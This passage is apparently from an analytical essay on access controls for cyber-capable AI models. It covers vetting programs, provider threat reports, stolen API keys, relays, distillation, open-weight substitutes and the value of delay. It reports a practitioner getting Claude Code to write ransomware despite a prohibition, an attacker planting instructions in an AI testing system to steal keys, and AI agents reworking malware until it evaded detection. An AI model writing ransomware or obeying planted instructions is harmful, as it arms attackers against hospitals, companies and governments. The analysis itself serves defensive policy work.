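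Legitimate defenders may be denied access because of the country they work in. OpenAI restricts access in what it calls high-risk jurisdictions. Anthropic considers the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel the organisation to provide access. An honest hospital might be refused because its government could order it to hand over its login.

The concern is reasonable, but the hospital has done nothing wrong, and it gets less help because of a risk it cannot remove, even though attackers may still target it. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations abroad eligible for the Specialized tier. That may help a foreign power company or bank more than a hospital that needs only the Defense tier. Where the law allows, a restricted defender could instead use open-weight models, which attackers can also use.

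### Has a vetted user misused the access?

In the documents describing these programs, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports an attack by a vetted user. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because the current tiers are only months old and the documents don't give figures for how many members have lost access or why. A company might also miss an attack that resembled authorised testing.

In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026), a security practitioner, describes joining the original Cyber Verification Program in April. Anthropic approved him within days for dual-use work but warned him that activities such as writing ransomware were still prohibited. He then tested the limits and got Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, to write ransomware.

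Helton concludes that the vetting was not robust, but approving him may have been correct, since he seems to be a genuine security practitioner. The safeguards that should have remained after approval failed more clearly. A provider that relaxes its checks for a verified user still needs to block the few things that no member may do, especially if someone might have stolen the account.

Anthropic has since replaced that single level of access with three tiers and added requirements for evidence and account security, so Helton's test doesn't show how well the current program works. But Anthropic still aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, and a quick review must rely heavily on documents and what applicants say about themselves.

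Helton compares the program to know-your-customer rules for banks. Banks verify identity, learn what normal activity looks like, and examine risky customers more closely. US law can also hold them responsible for ignoring what those customers do. He suspects that AI companies may face similar questions about liability after a serious attack, and wonders whether ineffective checks would protect them in court. The risk of liability gives providers a reason to improve their vetting, but it could also lead them to turn away honest applicants who are hard to verify.

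### Gatekeeping and dependence on two companies

Selective access gives OpenAI and Anthropic power over the security industry as well as over attackers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that competitive advantage used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, but now also depends on access to models. A security firm that is denied access may have to compete with rivals that find flaws faster.

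Some criteria go beyond the applicant's own conduct. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. A firm with excellent security could therefore be denied access because of its clients.

Both companies reply that they want to widen access. OpenAI expects to admit more people as it gets better at verifying identity and monitoring misuse. Anthropic says it wants to reach defenders as widely as it responsibly can. Applicants it refuses can keep using its general models and reapply after seven days. These replies address the criticism that the programs are too exclusive, but each company still judges its own decisions. Anthropic's help page describes no outside appeal, and says the company may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity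 that violates its policies. If the companies published the number of approvals, refusals and withdrawals by type of applicant and region, outsiders could at least check for favouritism.

The concern about dependence is harder to answer, because defenders who have built a routine around one model can lose access to that model without doing anything wrong, as users of Mythos 5 did in June. They can also lose a model through ordinary product changes. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber in May 2026, now offers it only to customers who already have approval, and will remove it from the API on February 1, 2027. Those customers can move to a newer model, but some may need further approval first.

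A team can reduce this risk by joining both programs, though a small team may struggle to meet two sets of security requirements. For work that cannot stop, keeping a downloaded open-weight model as a backup is sensible even if it finds fewer flaws, because no provider can withdraw it.

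## What recorded attacks show

Most of the evidence about access controls comes from tests or from rules that the companies set for themselves. In threat reports, providers and security firms describe real attackers they have caught. These reports can show that attackers have used a given route to a model, but not how often.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one of the most detailed reports on recorded attacks, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports every quarter, drawing on misuse of Google's Gemini models and on break-ins that its Mandiant unit investigates for victims, so Google also learns of some attacks in which nobody used Gemini.

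### Every route appears in the record

Attackers have reached AI models through their own accounts, stolen API keys, relays and hijacked tools, and have also used open-weight models. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes the open-weight case, which comes from Google's September findings.

| Route to the model | Attacker | What the attacker did | Reported by |
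|---|---|---|---|
| Own accounts | Chinese-speaking group in Changsha | Targeted about 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| Stolen API keys | French-speaking hacktivist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets | Anthropic |
| Reseller or proxy | China-linked espionage group | Pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a relay | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Hijacked tool | Russian-speaking criminal | Took API keys from an AI company's testing system | Anthropic |
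| Open-weight model | Suspected China-linked group | Ran models inside hacked cloud accounts | SiliconANGLE |

The Changsha group included two undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive security. Its AI agents searched for flaws day and night, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic banned the accounts associated with the group, which suggests that the group had opened them itself.

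Attackers often use one route to gain another, so this sorting is rough. The Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which exposed its API keys for several providers. The attacker then used those keys directly. A later campaign from the same infrastructure used similar methods against about 30 AI companies in four days. The attacker tried to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed.

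People who buy access from a reseller may not get the model they paid for. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials and sold them to other resellers.

Anthropic accuses two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of passing their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. It says Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, thought Moonshot's Kimi model was analysing surveillance footage of a targeted person. Anthropic could not have identified that user from its account records, because the accounts belonged to a relay network.

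### From one state campaign to many attackers

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out autonomous attacks. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated. Free software now reproduces much of the group's harness, so imitators don't have to build their own.

A Russian espionage actor that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 ran one of the later campaigns. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports that link the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The actor targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone makers, and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. In a separate intrusion at a North African government agency, it took more than 300,000 national identity records.

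AI handled much of GTG-20006's work, from setting up infrastructure to organising what the group stole. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until it escaped detection. People mainly refined the workflows, though they still made each targeting decision. Anthropic disrupted the activity but does not say how the group got access to Claude or how long it had been using it. Microsoft separately described one of the group's methods in July, which gives some outside support to part of Anthropic's account.

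ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic found several clusters of suspected affiliates using Claude. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

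The affiliates also stole AI API keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks. During that time they compromised a French retail chain and continued attacking a nonprofit they had already broken into. Anthropic eventually banned accounts associated with the affiliates and worked with the authorities and victims.

In November, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The attack system used both frontier models and models that the attackers could host themselves. The stolen data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack system deployed against real targets.

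More autonomous attacks aren't necessarily more harmful. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it found, and that no campaign depended on an entirely new technique. AI mainly let a few people do the work of a team. Anthropic's estimate of the size of this uplift relies on investigators' judgment of how many people such campaigns used to need, and nobody has compared these attackers with similar ones who had no AI.

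### Direct access under somebody else's name

In the campaigns that Anthropic describes most fully, the attackers had direct access to the model. They wrote its instructions, chose the targets and used the results as they liked. None of these campaigns ran through a managed service or a scanner with a fixed job. The hijacking of the testing system is especially informative because the criminal already had some influence over an AI tool and used it to get keys that gave him full control of a model.

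The cases support the view that attackers want direct access, but they also show that a provider can be wrong about who is using its model. Checking customers' identities would not have helped against the French-speaking hacktivist, who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

Criminals now run businesses selling stolen access to AI models. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, Okta, 2026) describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for AI use he had never authorised. Another organisation was billed nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. Techzine reported on a marketplace that sold hijacked access at a 40–60% discount. Criminals therefore have reason to steal keys both to sell them and to attack others at the victim's expense.

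Marketplace prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. Google sees growing demand, but prices would also rise if providers and their customers had made stolen access scarcer, so the increase alone doesn't show whether access controls are failing. Much of the demand may come from people who want cheap AI for ordinary work, or who live where the provider doesn't offer its service.

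Fairly ordinary controls would help most against a stolen key. A spending limit would have stopped the charges long before they reached nearly $1 million. Anthropic already makes verified defenders replace their API keys within seven days, and the same rule for everyone would have cut off the key that the ShinyHunters affiliates used for three weeks. An intruder who still had access to the victim's systems might have taken the replacement key too, but the victim would have had another chance to notice the intrusion.

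Speed is a harder problem. In one ShinyHunters case, attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Google described another criminal group that used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours. A provider that takes a day to review suspicious activity would be too late to stop attacks this fast, though it could prevent later ones. Only an automatic block could act in time, but automatic blocks also interrupt the most defenders.

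### Why Anthropic found no cyber misuse of Fable or Mythos

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its strongest models for this kind of work. The attackers in its cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This may be because the safeguards worked, because the newer models had not been available for long enough, or because Anthropic failed to detect misuse.

The best evidence that Fable's safeguards worked comes from an attempt to copy its cyber capabilities. Anthropic says researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to distil those capabilities by training a model on Fable's answers before they released GLM 5.3, but gave up when the safeguards degraded the results. They switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

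But Zhipu needed many good answers, while an attacker might need only one working exploit. Fable's safeguards could therefore have frustrated Zhipu and still let an occasional attack through.

Fable's fallback to Opus 4.8 also complicates the count, because Anthropic may record an attack that began on Fable as misuse of Opus. This would still be a success for the safeguards, since the attacker got a weaker model, but a record of no misuse of Fable would not mean that no attacker had tried it.

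Limited access to the models explains at least part of the result. Because of Fable 5's June release and suspension, the public could use it for only about 65 of the 274 days the threat report covers. Mythos was open only to selected organisations, so most attackers would have had to steal access to it.

That could explain the absence of cases if Anthropic found few in total, but is unlikely to if it found many, and Anthropic has published only some of the cases it found. Suppose it found cases at a steady rate, and that one in five attackers would have chosen Fable while it was available if it had no special safeguards. Fable would then be involved in about 5% of all cases. The chance that no case involved Fable would be about 60% if Anthropic found ten cases in total, and under 1% if it found 100.

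The September report probably omits some misuse that Anthropic had not yet found. The stolen key lasted three weeks and the hacktivist's campaign a month, so Anthropic might not yet have discovered an attack that began on Fable in August. An attacker using a stolen key would have been especially hard to spot. But Anthropic was keeping most Fable traffic for 30 days and watching the model closely after its suspension, so a large campaign would have been easier to detect on Fable than on an older model.

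The safeguards probably discouraged some attackers, as they discouraged Zhipu, but two months of general use is too short to show how well they work over time. The finding also covers only the period before Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September.

### What providers cannot count

Providers report the misuse they catch on their own services, so the number of recorded cases for any access route is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that somebody detects and chooses to report. Nobody can calculate the number of attempts from the recorded cases without knowing that share.

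This makes it impossible to rank the routes by counting cases. Suppose that a year's threat reports contain 40 attacks from attackers' own accounts, ten with stolen keys and two with open-weight models. These invented figures fit two very different situations:

| Route | Reported attacks | Attempts if investigators catch half on every route | Attempts if they catch 80%, 10% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
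| Own account | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| Stolen API key | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Open-weight model | 2 | 4 | 200 |

If every route were equally likely to be detected, the published cases would suggest that attackers' own accounts are by far the most common route, but with unequal detection the same cases could appear even if own accounts were the least common. Detection does seem unequal, because a provider can see its own customers, has more trouble noticing someone using stolen access, and cannot see a model running on somebody else's computer. Even the true number of attempts would not show which route is most dangerous, since some routes may lead to more successful or more harmful attacks.

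Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Google Threat Intelligence Group found in May that malicious users, like other users, most often use language models for research and troubleshooting.

Differences between companies' reports are just as hard to interpret. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. IT Brew (2025) noted that the company saw no evidence of attackers using its models to produce new offensive capabilities. The case studies in OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), are mostly about scams and covert influence campaigns, while Anthropic's September report opens with hacking. Hackers may prefer Claude, but the companies may also differ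 in what they look for, what they publish and when they were looking, since models improved a great deal between February and September.

Investigations that start with a victim or an attacker's server can find misuse that an AI provider's monitoring misses. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that Google found the fully automated attack system on a server that the system's operators had left exposed. In May, Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. It did not think they had used Gemini, so monitoring Gemini would not have revealed the exploit. Google told the software's maker about the flaw, which may have prevented a mass attack.

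Recorded attacks over-represent careless attackers. Google says that fully automated systems leave noisy traces, which makes them easier to find. A more careful group that used AI only to prepare its tools might leave no sign that it had done so.

### Where attackers go when one door closes

If a provider blocks an attacker, the attacker may move to another model. The clearest example is Zhipu's switch from Fable to models with weaker safeguards, although Zhipu was trying to train a model, not break into anything. Its researchers knew which safeguards had stopped them and chose their next targets accordingly.

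Attackers can also move easily between accounts within one provider's service. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly shifted to a second pool of accounts. Attackers often have several models available before anyone blocks them. OpenAI reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that they may use different models at different points in an operation.

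SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) describes state-backed groups from China and Iran using Gemini for research, translation and attack preparation. Google disables the accounts and projects it identifies. The article predicts that attackers will "move, adapt and carry on", as they always have.

Determined groups will probably find a substitute after a ban, but they may have to use a weaker model, pay more for stolen access, or spend time rebuilding a workflow that depended on the old model. A control that moves an attacker from Fable to Opus 4.8 does not stop every attack, but Opus 4.8 was about a tenth as successful as Mythos 5 at writing Firefox exploits. Switching cancels the benefit of a control only if the substitute is about as good for the attack in question.

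Open-weight models are the substitute that providers can do least about. The suspected China-linked group in Google's September findings ran them on computers it had broken into, so no API provider could monitor its prompts and it did not have to pay for hardware. The operators of the automated system that Google found in November evidently found locally hosted models useful too, but they still used hosted frontier models alongside them.

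The threat reports don't measure how far open-weight models trail hosted ones at cyber tasks, and the gap must vary with the task. Scores on the CyberGym benchmark show why even a lag of several months could matter. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) listed a best result of 28.9% in February, and GPT-5.6 later scored 83.6%. The best models clearly improved quickly, although the paper may not have included the newest results and the test conditions may have differed.

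Distillation may shorten the lag. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards. If the copy's developer releases it openly, anyone can use it and no provider can intervene. Anthropic's research suggests that a distilled model can gain cyber abilities even when few of the copied answers concern cybersecurity. A cyber classifier would therefore not be enough to prevent this, because it would let most of the exchanges through. Both sources have an interest in the matter, since Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and Meserole's Frontier Model Forum represents large American developers.

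### What a delay is worth

Zhuo and colleagues argue that access controls stop working once capable models become widely available. Someone can leak a model's parameters, copy its abilities or develop an equivalent, and nobody can add better safeguards to copies already downloaded. They also point out that an attacker who can try thousands of targets cheaply needs only a few successes, so a somewhat weaker model may still be profitable. They want defenders to develop offensive AI in controlled settings and use it to find weaknesses before attackers do.

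Supporters of access controls can accept most of this and still want the controls. A restriction that fails after six months still gives defenders six months to find and fix flaws while attackers can't find them as easily. Meserole wants defenders to get advanced cyber capabilities first, and argues that recent models' abilities fit a trend researchers had forecast. If so, defenders can plan for the delay to end, even if they don't know exactly when it will.

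The value of the delay depends on how fast defenders use it. Suppose that a new model can find a fixed set of flaws, that defenders have the model first, and that they repair a constant share *r* of the remaining flaws each month. After *t* months they have repaired:

1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

| Months before attackers get a similar model | Flaws repaired at 15% a month | Flaws repaired at 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
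| 3 | 39% | 14% |
| 6 | 62% | 26% |
| 12 | 86% | 46% |

In this invented example, faster defenders achieve more in six months than slower ones do in a year. Helping defenders repair software faster can therefore help as much as keeping attackers away from a model for longer. The example favors defenders, because it counts a flaw as repaired only when everyone has installed the patch, and in practice some people never do.

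Patches can also help attackers, because the code a patch changes shows anyone who studies it where the flaw was. The fully automated system that Google found works out flaws from new patches and attacks systems that have not installed them. Riley reports that Google thinks attackers may find this more efficient than looking for zero-days. It may also need a less capable model, since the patch narrows the search for the flaw.

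The time between a flaw's disclosure and a working exploit can now be very short. When two flaws in a print-management program were disclosed, attackers were already exploiting them, and security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign began that probably relied on AI-built exploits and eventually hit hundreds of organisations. However, AI doesn't always produce working exploits. After developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto reports that most did not work.

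Restricting the strongest models does little against attacks that weaker models can build from a patch. It should help more with unknown flaws, but attacks on those have also increased. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. One month is too little to show a trend, and better detection could account for some of the rise. The figures also don't include how many attackers used AI. Still, defenders had early access to Mythos from April, and the number had not fallen by August.

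Delay helps most with software that updates itself, such as a web browser, because a repair can reach most users within days. It helps much less with the small water companies, hospitals and local governments that Meserole considers most exposed. An organisation that installs updates by hand twice a year could fix nothing during a three-month delay, and would then face attackers who had the new model and could study the patches.
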